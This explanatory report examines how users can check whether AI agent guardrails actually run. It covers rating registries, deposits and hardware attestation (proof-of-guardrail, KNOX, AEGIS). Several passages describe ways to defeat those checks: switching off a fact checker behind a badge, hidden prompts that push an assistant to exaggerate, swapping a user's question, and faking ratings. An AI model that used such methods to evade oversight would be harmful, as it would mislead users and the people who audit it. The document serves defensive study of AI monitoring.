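Some of the most important evidence is outside the software. An auditor could interview staff and read internal messages to learn who had permission to turn the fact checker off, whether anyone objected, and why the company left the badge up.

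## Can ratings, deposits and registries keep developers honest?

Customers who can't afford an audit may still be able to make cheating unprofitable by leaving bad ratings, requiring a deposit that the developer forfeits for breaking a promise, or checking a public registry before dealing with an unknown agent. These methods are cheap enough for a hobbyist's Telegram bot, but they work only if somebody notices the broken promise.

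### Why good guardrails may not pay

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, and buyers then offer even less.

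The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose users would pay $30 a month for an assistant with a working fact checker and $10 for one without. The checked assistant costs $22 a month to run and the unchecked one $5. If half of all assistants run the checker and nobody can tell which, users will pay about $20. Honest developers then lose $2 a month on each user, so they leave the market or switch the checker off. Once users realise that only unchecked assistants remain, they will pay only $10. Nobody can then buy a checked assistant, although users would pay $8 a month more than it costs to run.

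Akerlof also discussed remedies, such as guarantees and brand names. These depend on buyers eventually discovering what they bought, as the buyer of a bad car usually does. Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) that buyers may never discover this for some purchases. For example, a patient whose appendix is removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. Economists now call products credence goods if buyers can't readily judge their quality even after use.

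A guardrail that rarely acts is a credence good, meaning that users cannot easily judge its quality even after using it. Suppose a developer switches off a filter that would block one ordinary reply in 1,000. A user who asks 50 questions then has about a 5% chance of receiving at least one reply that the filter would have blocked. If half of the users who receive one recognise it as bad and give one star, while everyone else gives five, the average rating falls only from 5 to about 4.9. Even fewer users may notice a missing fact checker, because a false statement can look just like a true one, and a customer who loses money on ALICE stock may blame the market.

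Ratings could even reward the cheat. A bot that skips a slow check such as Loki will seem faster and may earn better reviews.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that customers can give a task to an agent from a provider they don't know if they can easily check the result, as with a mathematical proof. Otherwise, they need a provider they already trust or expensive supervision. Even when a fact-checked answer looks easy to check, checking whether the fact checker ran is a separate and much harder task.

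### What ERC-8004 records

The most developed attempt to give unknown agents a public record is *ERC-8004*, a draft standard that De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed in August 2025. It uses blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain and no single operator can quietly rewrite. The standard has three registries and works on Ethereum and other blockchains that run the same kind of program.

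| Registry | What it records | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, with a link to a file that gives its name, description and service addresses | Anyone can register an agent; its owner, or an operator the owner appoints, can then update the entry |
| Reputation | A number, two optional labels and an optional link to supporting evidence | Any account except those of the agent's owner and operators |
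| Validation | A request to check a piece of work, and a result from 0 to 100 | The owner or an operator makes the request and names the validator; only that validator can answer |

An agent's owner can transfer its token, so a buyer could take over an identity with good ratings that the previous owner earned. Reviewers can revoke a rating, but the original entry stays visible.

The validation registry comes closest to addressing guardrails. A validator might repeat the agent's work and compare the results, check a mathematical proof, or check a statement from secure hardware about which program ran. But the owner chooses the validator, so a dishonest developer could name one it controls. Users would still have to decide which validators to believe, much as they would with auditors.

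Ethereum's *ERC 8004* specification states that its registries cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. It also warns that one person can inflate a rating by posing as many reviewers, and predicts that other services will emerge to judge which reviewers deserve trust.

### What the registries contained in May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every identity and reputation entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May. It found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

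Few of the registrations described a usable agent. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. That is about 12,000 agents, and a listed service may not work. On Ethereum, 53% of entries had no link to a file. Many of the empty entries may be harmless, because people can reserve an identity before they build the agent, and some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users.

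The ratings were a poor guide to quality. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task, so nothing showed that the reviewer had used the agent. The numbers also weren't comparable, because some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, even under the same label, and a few hundred entries reported an agent's revenue.

It was also easy to manipulate the average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect scores of 100 needed to raise the average to a target *t* is

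*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up

An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two perfect scores to reach 90. On all three blockchains, the typical agent needed only one perfect score, which cost about 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The registry also accepts numbers far outside the usual scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

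Xiong and colleagues looked for manipulation by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers who shared a first funder as probably coordinated, which covered 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have had no ratings. A shared funder doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, because an exchange or a platform may send money to many unrelated customers. But the largest groups with a shared funder also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which suggests that the reviews were automated.

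For agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised the average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

More recent figures suggest that the registries have grown a lot but their ratings have not become much more informative. In *Where anyone was rated*, ASPERN, a company that sells data on agents, counted 2.36 million registrations in early December 2026 across a wider range of blockchains. Ten accounts had written 34% of the 912,753 ratings it had read, and 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer. On 2 December, the company contacted 2,520 servers that host agents, and 369 responded successfully.

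Xiong and colleagues could not study the validation registry because nobody had deployed it on the main networks of the three blockchains. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it in April as running only on test networks while a working group finished the procedure for hardware evidence. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that its own blockchain had joined the standard, but only with the identity and reputation registries. There appears to have been no public confirmation since then of a validation registry on the main networks. The validation registry, the part of the standard best suited to guardrails, therefore seems to have no record of real use.

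Xiong and colleagues recommend several repairs to the reputation registry, including fixed scales, medians instead of averages, a limit on each reviewer's influence and proof that the reviewer paid for the service. These would make the ratings a much better record of what customers experienced. But even an honest, paying customer usually can't tell whether an agent's guardrail was on, so the repairs would do little to show whether safety measures run.

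### When is a reputation worth keeping?

Even accurate ratings deter cheating only if the developer has something to lose. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a developer who, in each period, either builds a reputation by serving customers honestly for a fee or exploits it by taking part of the money they have entrusted to the agent. A developer who cheats forfeits its own deposit and then has to rebuild from a poor reputation, perhaps under a new name.

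Let *v* be the amount of business that the agent's reputation attracts in a period. An honest developer earns a share *f* of it, and a cheat can take a share *s*. The deposit is a share *d* of the business, and locking it up costs the developer a fraction *a* of its value each period. Good work costs *c*, and starting again costs *R*. A dollar in the next period is worth *b* dollars today, where *b* is less than 1. Cheating pays if

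(*s* − *d*)*v* − *R* + *b* × (future value after restarting) > (*f* − *ad*)*v* − *c* + *b* × (future value of the current reputation)

A better reputation brings in more fees in future but also gives the developer more money to steal now. In their simulations, Gatta and colleagues usually assume that an honest developer earns 6% of the business and a cheat can take 70%. On $100 of business per period, the developer can earn $6 every period or steal $70 once. If *b* is 0.9, the endless stream of $6 fees is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = $60 today. The theft is worth more, so a growing reputation makes cheating more tempting. If the developer is more patient and *b* is 0.95, the fees are worth $120, and a growing reputation encourages honesty. This comparison leaves out the cost of good work and any gains or costs from starting again, and it assumes that each transaction barely changes the reputation.

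A deposit can make honesty more profitable than cheating. With *b* at 0.9 and a deposit of $20 per $100 of business, the cheat keeps only $50. If locking up the deposit costs 3% of its value per period, the honest developer's income falls to $5.40 per period, worth $54 in total. In the model, the deposit's cost also makes extra business less profitable, which gives honest developers less reason to invest in quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise setting the deposit no higher than necessary to prevent cheating.

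The threat of a bad reputation is weaker when a disgraced developer can easily return under another name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that this also hurts honest newcomers, since customers have reason to distrust anyone without a history. Gatta and colleagues add that forcing a cheat to start from nothing usually deters more than letting it keep its old identity with a somewhat lower score. If a guardrail failure led to one bad review among hundreds, that score would barely fall.

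*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a way to make penalties harder to escape. If an agent forfeited a deposit on one blockchain, a record of the forfeiture would stay on its shared identity even after the agent cut its link to that blockchain. But unless the shared identity is tied to a real person or company, the developer could still abandon it and create another.

The model fits theft better than skipped guardrails because, in the model, cheating always forfeits the deposit and better work always earns better ratings. For guardrails, the calculation must also include the chance of getting caught.

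### How large would the penalty have to be?

Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose skipping a guardrail saves a developer $200 a month, and the chance of being caught in any month is 1%. The average monthly penalty is 1% of the loss on being caught, so a developer who cares only about money will run the guardrail if

0.01 × loss > $200

The loss must therefore exceed $20,000. The threshold would be $2,000 if the chance of being caught were 10%, and $200,000 if it were 0.1%.

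A developer who is caught loses future profits as well as the deposit. One who earns $500 a month and would need six months to rebuild the business under a new name already has $3,000 at stake, so the deposit would have to exceed $17,000 to bring the total above $20,000. At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up that much money costs about $71 a month. A hobbyist who spends $91 a year on a server is unlikely to agree to this. A bank could lose far more than $20,000 in a scandal even without a deposit, so a small chance of exposure may be enough to keep it honest.

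Mistaken accusations make large deposits riskier for honest developers. Guardrails miss some bad replies even when they run, so an honest developer may appear to have skipped them. If an honest developer has a 0.5% chance each month of losing the deposit by mistake, and a cheat has a 1% chance of losing it, cheating adds only 0.5 percentage points of risk. The deposit needed to deter cheating is then $40,000, twice what it would be without mistaken accusations, and the honest developer would lose an average of $200 a month. If both were equally likely to be accused, even a very large deposit would not deter cheating.

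### Who decides that a developer cheated?

ERC-8004 leaves deposits and penalties to other systems, which need a way to establish that a breach occurred. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes a general difficulty called the oracle problem. When a rule depends on a condition, everyone has to trust whoever measures that condition. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, proposes to avoid this by using only conditions that anyone can recalculate from public records. This remedy doesn't work for an ordinary hosted agent, because there is no public record of whether the guardrail ran on the developer's private server.

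One way to settle disputes is to repeat the work. In a forum thread about the *ERC-8004* standard, a developer describes a system, AgentChain, in which the worker locks up a deposit before returning a result. Anyone can then challenge the result. The two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation. This takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. A proof of the disputed step then decides who loses their deposit.

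This could work well for a calculation that others can repeat exactly. It is much harder to apply to ALICE's assistant, because a challenger would need the private prompt, the tool results and a way to reproduce the model's partly random choices. Even then, the challenger could not tell from a matching result whether the fact checker had run if it would have approved the reply unchanged.

Several validators could also sign a result, as the draft *ERC-8294* proposes for the validation registry. This makes it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly validator. But if the validators see only the finished reply, adding more of them doesn't help them tell whether the safety measures ran.

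Ratings and deposits are most useful when a breach is obvious, such as when a payment disappears, a task is never delivered or a service stops responding. The developer must also have a reputation or deposit worth more than the gain from cheating. Users can't easily tell when a bot skips a guardrail, and if the bot belongs to a hobbyist, its developer may also have too little to lose.

Better detection would allow smaller deposits. In the example above, a loss of just over $200 would be enough if every skipped guardrail were detected within the month. A validation registry could help by storing hardware evidence that the guardrail ran. If that evidence came with each reply, the user could reject any reply without it, rather than wait for a bad rating or a penalty to change the developer's behaviour.

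## How can a developer prove that a guardrail ran without showing the prompt?

A developer can provide evidence that a guardrail ran by running it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The TEE can sign a statement identifying the program it loaded, and anyone can check the signature remotely. In March 2026, Jin and colleagues used this to build proof-of-guardrail, which shows that a reply passed through a public guardrail while keeping the developer's prompt secret.

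### A program its operator cannot look into

The administrator of an ordinary server can read its memory, replace its programs and edit its logs. ALICE could therefore produce a flawless log of fact checks that never happened.

A TEE takes away this power over one part of the machine. In many TEEs, the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for use in a calculation. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protects the data and the code even if an attacker controls the operating system. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys. Intel, AMD and Arm have designed versions for other computers, and cloud companies rent them out.

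Jin and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each enclave is a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with its own share of a rented server's processors and memory. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* explains that an enclave has no permanent storage, no way to log in and no network connection except a local link to the rented server. Even someone with full administrator rights on that server cannot reach the enclave's data or programs. AWS's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, enforces this separation, so users have to trust AWS.

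The developer can still shut the enclave down, withhold its messages and choose the program it starts with, but cannot watch or change that program once it is running. The user therefore needs to find out which program the developer chose.

### Remote attestation

When a TEE loads a program, the platform calculates a hash of the program, called the measurement. The program can later request a document containing the measurement, which the platform signs with a key that neither the program nor the developer holds. This process, called remote attestation, lets someone far away check the signature and compare the measurement with the hash of a program they know. Unlike a promise signed by ALICE, this signature comes from the platform that measured the program.

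*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines standard terms for the parties involved. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier compares it with expected values, and the relying party decides what to do. For example, a bank's computer might reject a machine whose software it can't confirm. Someone chatting with a bot can be both verifier and relying party, or a messaging platform could verify the evidence for all its users.

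Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". A correct measurement identifies the program, but someone has to read the program to find out what it does.

Proof-of-guardrail lets a developer keep the prompt secret by dividing the agent into a public program, which the TEE measures, and a private part, which it doesn't. If the TEE measured the whole agent, including the prompt, users would receive a hash that they couldn't match to anything they had read.

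### Proof-of-guardrail, step by step

The public part is a wrapper program *f*, which contains the guardrail *g* and its settings. The private part is the developer's agent, including the system prompt, which *f* receives as a secret input *s*. The process has five steps:

1. The developer loads *f* into the TEE, and the platform records its measurement, *m* = Hash(*f*). Nothing private is inside yet.
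2. The developer passes in the private agent *s*. The measurement doesn't change, so two developers with different prompts and the same wrapper have the same *m*.
3. When a question *x* arrives, *f* runs the agent and sends every input, tool call and reply through the guardrail. The result is a reply *r*.
4. *f* calculates a commitment, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and asks the TEE for an attestation. The TEE signs a document containing both *m* and *d*.
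5. The user receives the reply and the document, and checks the signature, the measurement and the commitment.

Each check catches a different kind of cheating. The signature exposes a document that ALICE made up. The measurement exposes a real TEE running the wrong program, such as a wrapper without the fact checker. It also exposes a filter whose threshold was secretly raised, because the settings are part of *f*. The commitment exposes a real document that ALICE copied from another conversation.

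The platform will sign whatever data the program gives it, whether or not that data is a guarded reply. The commitment is meaningful only because anyone can read *f* and confirm that it commits only to replies that went through *g*. The proof therefore needs both the hardware, to show which program ran, and the public code, to show what that program does.

### Checking one reply

The project page by Jin and colleagues continues the ALICE example with the fact checker switched on. When the user again asks whether to invest in ALICE stock, the assistant answers that the stock has shown mixed signals and suggests consulting a licensed adviser. The user then requests the attestation, which contains the fields below. PCR (platform configuration register) is AWS's name for the place where it records a measurement.

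| Field | Value in the example | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Response | "ALICE stock has shown mixed..." | Compare it with the reply in the chat |
| Certificates | A chain ending in AWS's root certificate | Check every signature in the chain, then the signature on the document |
| PCR0 | c6d10c... | Compare it with the expected hash of the whole enclave image |
| PCR2 | 998908... | Compare it with the expected hash of the application, including the guardrail |
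| Custom digest | 27d0dff5... | Hash the response with SHA-256 and compare |
| Timestamp | 1730461696000 | Check that the document is recent |

The certificates work like those of a website. Each one confirms the key used to sign the next, starting from a root certificate that AWS publishes. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* gives the root certificate's fingerprint, so users can check that they have the real one.

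The signed part of the document has room for only a small amount of extra data, so the wrapper puts a hash of the response there and leaves the full text outside. If anyone alters the text, it will no longer match the hash. A matching hash doesn't show that the text is the same as the message in the chat, so the user has to compare those too.

An example conversation in the paper shows why. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token. The bot's visible answer begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", and the bot adds that the attestation document contains its exact response. But the document's text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The advice is the same, but the proof doesn't cover the message the user read. The model probably wrote the answer once for the attestation and again for the chat.

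Readers can't repeat the ALICE check from the project page because its values seem to be placeholders. Its digest, 27d0dff5, also appears in the paper's example about the token, although different texts should have different hashes. The timestamp corresponds to 1 November 2024, more than a year before the paper.

The page's instructions are also incomplete because they tell users to compare only PCR2, which AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* defines as the measurement of the application. PCR1 covers the kernel (the operating system's core) and the files that start it. A developer could alter the kernel without changing PCR2, and the altered kernel could interfere with the guardrail while it runs. PCR0 would reveal the change because it covers the whole image. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, advises users to check all three values. The developer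 could easily fix this by publishing the other expected values too.

Users should also reject a document whose measurements are all zeros. AWS issues such a document when the developer starts an enclave in debug mode, which is meant for finding faults.

### What the proof establishes

If all the checks succeed, the user knows that the TEE ran *f* on the question *x* and that *f* returned *r*. The user doesn't know which secret input it used. In symbols, the proof establishes that

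there is some *s* for which *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*)

The formula is slightly simplified, because the model's random choices and the answers from outside services also affect the reply.

Suppose the guardrail is a filter that blocks any reply containing the word "guaranteed". ALICE's assistant could obtain a proof for "ALICE stock may rise", but not for "ALICE stock is guaranteed to rise". The proof for the first reply would be valid whether the prompt asked for neutral information or a sales pitch.

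The developer could even write the reply by hand and put it in the prompt with an instruction to repeat it word for word, so some *s* exists for almost any reply that the guardrail would allow. The formula therefore implies very little about how the agent arrived at its answer. It does imply that the guardrail checked the answer and let it through, a claim for which ALICE's "Fact-checked responses" badge offered no evidence.

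The secret input can also change from one reply to the next. ALICE could use a balanced prompt for a journalist and the sales prompt for everyone else. Both would receive valid proofs with the same measurement, because the measurement doesn't cover *s*.

### Proof instead of disclosure

Publishing an agent's prompt lets people read it but doesn't show that the service uses it. Proof-of-guardrail lets a developer show that the service used the guardrail without publishing the prompt, though the developer still has to make some other things public.

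| Part of the service | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Wrapper program, guardrail and settings | Everyone |
| Which outside services the wrapper may call, and how | Everyone |
| Any safety instruction the wrapper adds to the prompt | Everyone |
| Attestation document | Anyone who receives it; publishing it is safe |
| Question and reply | The user, the developer and the companies that carry or process them |
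| System prompt and other private parts of the agent | The developer and the model company |

The model company still receives the prompt, as the last row shows, because the prototype sends its requests to a model outside the enclave. Users and auditors don't see it. Most developers who rent a model already accept that the company receives their prompts.

The arrangement suits small developers who have expensive prompts but use somebody else's open-source guardrail. But a dishonest developer can study and evade a published guardrail more easily.

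In the ALICE demonstration, the wrapper adds an instruction to "provide factual, balanced information" and to recommend a licensed adviser. Users can read this instruction in the public code. The same prompt could still contain ALICE's private instruction to exaggerate, and the proof doesn't show which instruction the model will follow.

A TEE can also produce evidence about the prompt without revealing it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. An agency may want to hide its scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their writing to the model. The TEE measures the model, the scoring rules and the prompt template, and signs a record that links them to the application and the score. An appeals board could then confirm that the agency used the declared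 rules, although applicants never see them.

Proof-of-guardrail doesn't do this, but it could. The wrapper could hash the private agent and include the result in the commitment:

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*, Hash(*s*))

An auditor could read ALICE's prompt, confirm that it contained no instruction to mislead, and publish its hash. Users would then know that the audited prompt produced the reply they received, which neither an audit nor proof-of-guardrail can show alone. The developer would have to add random characters to a short prompt before hashing it, or outsiders could discover it by trying likely wordings. An auditor would also have to review each edit to the prompt.

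Bicakci describes a similar check in a Microsoft service that runs language models in a TEE under a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the hash of an agent's system prompt with an approved hash before each run. Its developers have tested it only in a simulation, and it gives outsiders no evidence because it produces no signed report.

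### The OpenClaw prototype

Jin and colleagues built their prototype around OpenClaw, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. The wrapper program is a complete enclave image containing a small Linux kernel, the supporting software OpenClaw needs, and a script that runs when the enclave starts. The script cuts off ordinary network access, sets up controlled routes to outside services, switches on the guardrails and starts the agent.

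The guardrail runs in a local proxy, a program inside the enclave that sits between OpenClaw and the model. The script makes this proxy the only model service OpenClaw can use, so every prompt to the model and every answer or tool request from it passes through the proxy. This assumes that the private agent cannot bypass the proxy by running its own commands inside the enclave.

The proxy waits for the model's complete answer before checking it. Many chatbots display a reply word by word, but the researchers switched this off to make the checks simpler. They note that guardrails that check text as it arrives would also work with their system.

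They then put the agent on Telegram as a bot. A user can ask it to attest an answer, or the bot can offer to do so when a question has high stakes. The bot first shows a short summary, which in the example includes the line "tee_verified: true". The user can then send "%attest%" to get the full document, which the proxy adds to the chat directly, so the model doesn't write any of it. The summary is ordinary text that any bot could print, so it isn't proof that the guardrail ran.

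### What the bot's proof leaves out

The bot commits only to its reply, so *d* is Hash(*r*) rather than Hash(*x*, *r*). The user learns that the guardrail passed the reply, but not which question that reply answered.

Suppose a user asks, "Should I put my savings into ALICE stock?" The developer, who carries the messages, intercepts this and instead asks the enclave, "Is it wise to keep some money for emergencies?" The enclave returns "Yes, that is a sensible step" with a valid attestation, and the developer forwards both to the user. The signature, measurement and commitment are all correct, and the timestamp is only seconds old. The guardrail would have had no grounds to block the reply, which was good advice for the question the enclave received.

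The full design prevents this swap because the user hashes their own question together with the reply, and the result doesn't match the commitment. In a long conversation, a reply such as "Yes" may depend on something the user wrote ten messages earlier, so the commitment would have to include the earlier messages as well.

Even the full design lets a developer reuse an old reply if someone asks exactly the same question again. The usual protection is a nonce, a random value that the verifier generates and uses once. AWS's format has a field for the nonce, and a copy of AWS's documentation in Rust Digger's *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* explains that including it in the signed document shows that the enclave is live and that nobody is reusing an older attestation. Users of the full design could get the same protection by adding a few random characters to their question.

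In his article on ClawGuard, the open-source release, Jin calls it a research prototype, not a production system. He lists encrypted communication between the user and the enclave as future work. This encryption would stop the developer from reading or swapping messages in transit, provided the user could confirm that the connection ended inside the enclave.

### The tampering tests

Besides the ten changes to guardrail code and the 100 to replies mentioned earlier, the researchers simulated tampering with the attestation document by changing a random byte in each of 100 trials. The checks caught every change in all three tests. Sahara AI's *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe* presents these results under a heading stating that the system caught every simulated attack.

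The result is accurate but not surprising, because hashes and signatures are designed to expose any change, so a correctly built system should score 100%. The trials show that the software calculates and compares these values as intended. A skilled attacker would avoid changes that the mathematics is certain to expose, and might instead look for a way to run commands inside the enclave, write a prompt that gets misleading text past the guardrail, or swap the user's question. The trials included none of these attacks, so they don't show how well the system would withstand such an attacker.

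100 random changes is a modest number even for a check for programming errors. The paper's example document has 6,484 characters, which represent about 4,860 bytes. If a mistake in the checking software left 1% of those bytes unprotected, 100 random changes would have about a 63% chance of hitting at least one unprotected byte.

Proof-of-guardrail doesn't stop a developer from skipping a guardrail, weakening it or falsely claiming to have one, although Sahara AI writes that it eliminates all three. The system only prevents the developer from producing a valid proof for a reply that the guardrail would have blocked. Users therefore benefit only if they ask for proof and distrust a bot that can't supply it.

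### How much slower is it?

Jin and colleagues timed two guardrails in the enclave and on an ordinary server. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, checked conversations from the ToxicChat dataset. The fact checker Loki checked answers to general-knowledge questions from the FacTool-KBQA dataset. The table shows average times in milliseconds.

| Task | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Increase |
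|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check (ToxicChat) | 547 | 421 | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply (ToxicChat) | 2,828 | 2,050 | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check (FacTool-KBQA) | 20,408 | 15,964 | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply (FacTool-KBQA) | 2,408 | 1,930 | 24.8% |

Producing the attestation takes about another 98 milliseconds, and checking it takes the user's computer about 5.

The paper reports an average slowdown of 34%. That matches the average of the two ToxicChat rows, but the average of all four rows is 30%. The difference is small, and the times varied so much that neither figure is precise. For example, writing a ToxicChat reply in the enclave took 2.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds.

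Percentages also don't show how long people wait. If the guardrail and the reply each run once, the enclave adds about 0.9 seconds to an exchange with Llama Guard and 4.9 seconds to one with Loki. The researchers consider this delay acceptable for chatbots that talk to humans, which seems right for Llama Guard. Loki, the fact checker, causes most of the wait with or without a proof. The enclave lengthens that wait from about 18 seconds to 23, but anyone willing to wait 18 seconds for a fact-checked answer might not mind.

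The researchers attribute the slowdown to encryption and to the network proxies that carry the enclave's traffic. A TEE may not have to slow an agent this much. *AgenTEE* (Haddadi, 2026) describes an agent whose control software, model and applications run in separate attested compartments on Arm hardware, with less than 5.15% overhead. That system keeps the model on the device, so its requests don't travel through proxies to a distant company. The two figures come from different hardware and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable.

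### What does it cost, and would it pay?

The prototype ran on a server that costs $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. A year of continuous use costs about $1,682 instead of $91, or 18.5 times as much. Jin and colleagues explain that the enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold its whole system in memory.

AWS charges nothing extra for the enclave. The cheap server in the comparison belongs to a family that can't host enclaves, and AWS requires Intel and AMD servers to have at least four virtual processors for enclaves. The price difference therefore comes mostly from machine size, and developers may be able to reduce it. AWS allows up to four enclaves on one server, so four bots could share the machine for about $420 a year each if they all fitted in its memory. The prices also exclude fees for the language model and the guardrail,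 which might cost more than the server if the bot is busy.

A company with thousands of customers can easily afford $1,682 a year, which is far less than any audit of an advanced AI system costs. A hobbyist who gives the bot away may not want to pay that much.

Jin and colleagues write that in markets with little trust, the gain in users' trust can outweigh the cost. This is plausible. In the invented market for fact-checked assistants described earlier, a developer who could prove the claim would earn $8 a month from each user, instead of the $5 an unchecked assistant earns. The larger server costs about $133 a month more, so the developer would need about 45 paying users to cover the difference.

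That calculation assumes that users understand the proof and will pay for what it shows. Nobody appears to have tested this. An experiment could offer people the same bot with a badge, with a proof or with neither, and measure which they choose and how much they pay. It would also have to measure how many people check the proof. If hardly anyone does, users might trust a developer with a fake proof as much as one with a real proof. A messaging platform could check proofs for users automatically and display the result.

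### Related systems since March 2026

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated Jin and colleagues' measurements or reported using proof-of-guardrail in a commercial service. Other researchers have built related systems, some of which address weaknesses in the prototype.

Xie and colleagues developed AEGIS, which protects the gateways that carry requests between agents and model companies. The part of the gateway that handles messages runs in an enclave and passes them on unchanged. A small program on the user's side checks the enclave's attestation before sending anything, then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The gateway's operator can still choose an account and count tokens for billing, but can't read or alter the conversation. AEGIS adds about six milliseconds per request.

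The kind of connection AEGIS uses could stop a bot's developer from swapping questions, although AEGIS itself contains no guardrail. Its message-handling code is public and only 851 lines long, which makes it easier to review. When the researchers planted ten violations of its security rules, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The OpenClaw enclave includes an operating system and several large software packages, so reviewing everything its measurement covers would take far more work.

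Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, go further in recording what an agent did. They designed their system for regulators who want to examine an agent before it goes on sale. A planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls, and a monitor inside the TEE blocks any call that doesn't match the next one on the list. The monitor records each action and decision in a chain of hashes:

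*c*ᵢ = Hash(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry number *i*, and *c*ᵢ₋₁ is the chain value after the previous entry. Removing, changing or reordering an entry changes the final value, so one hardware signature on that value protects the whole record. A regulator can see which actions the monitor allowed or blocked. A proof-of-guardrail doesn't provide such a record, so someone checking it has to work out from the public code which checks must have run.

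In tests with simulated tools, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. A separate check, which used a language model to detect breaches of privacy law, made some mistakes. The hardware attestation took about four milliseconds, and KNOX's own checks and records added less than 1% to the running time. That figure excludes the slowdown from running the models inside a TEE, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

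KNOX also has a faster way to sign many records. It creates a signing key inside the TEE at the start and has the hardware attest to that key once. Each later signature takes about 0.1 milliseconds. A busy bot could use the same method to avoid a new 98-millisecond hardware attestation for every reply.

Agents that work together need more than one proof. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents, lists protected memory, up-to-date attestations and reliable records of which agent sent each message among the requirements. If a travel agent's bot asks another company's bot for prices, a proof from the travel agent shows that its own guardrail checked the final reply. It doesn't show whether the other bot had a guardrail unless the travel agent's wrapper program requires a proof from that bot and checks it before using that bot's answer.

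## What does a valid proof leave unproved?

If ALICE turns its fact checker on and a customer gets a reply with a genuine attestation, the expected measurements and a matching commitment, the customer knows that the public wrapper program put the reply through the guardrail. The reply may still be false, biased or harmful. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. But in their company's publicity, Jin's article on ClawGuard calls the prototype a demonstration "that agent safety can be verifiable", although the prototype verifies only that a guardrail ran.

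### How many mistakes does a guardrail make?

Researchers usually describe a guardrail's accuracy by its recall, the share of unsafe items that it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.59 for unsafe items. For every 100 unsafe items, it therefore caught 54 and missed 46. Those 54 correct flags were 59% of about 92 flags in total (54 / 0.59), so the other 38 or so were safe items.

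How much a proof should reassure a user depends on how often the agent misbehaves. Suppose 1% of an agent's replies are unsafe. Of 10,000 replies, Llama Guard 3 would pass 46 of the 100 unsafe ones and 8,811 of the 9,900 safe ones, based on the 89% pass rate measured for safe items. About 0.5% of the replies that came with a proof would be unsafe, compared with 1% without the guardrail. The guardrail would also block about 1,089 safe replies, roughly 20 for each unsafe one it stopped. Losing that many good replies would tempt a developer to loosen the settings, although the measurement would expose the change.

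The Loki fact checker caught 81% of the false items in a test, and 71% of its flags were correct. Of the items it passed as factual, 26% were false. That share would be lower for an agent that rarely makes false statements, because the test contained more false items than true ones. But Loki also flagged 39% of the true items, so a service that withheld everything Loki flagged would lose more than a third of its correct answers.

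### Are newer guardrails better?

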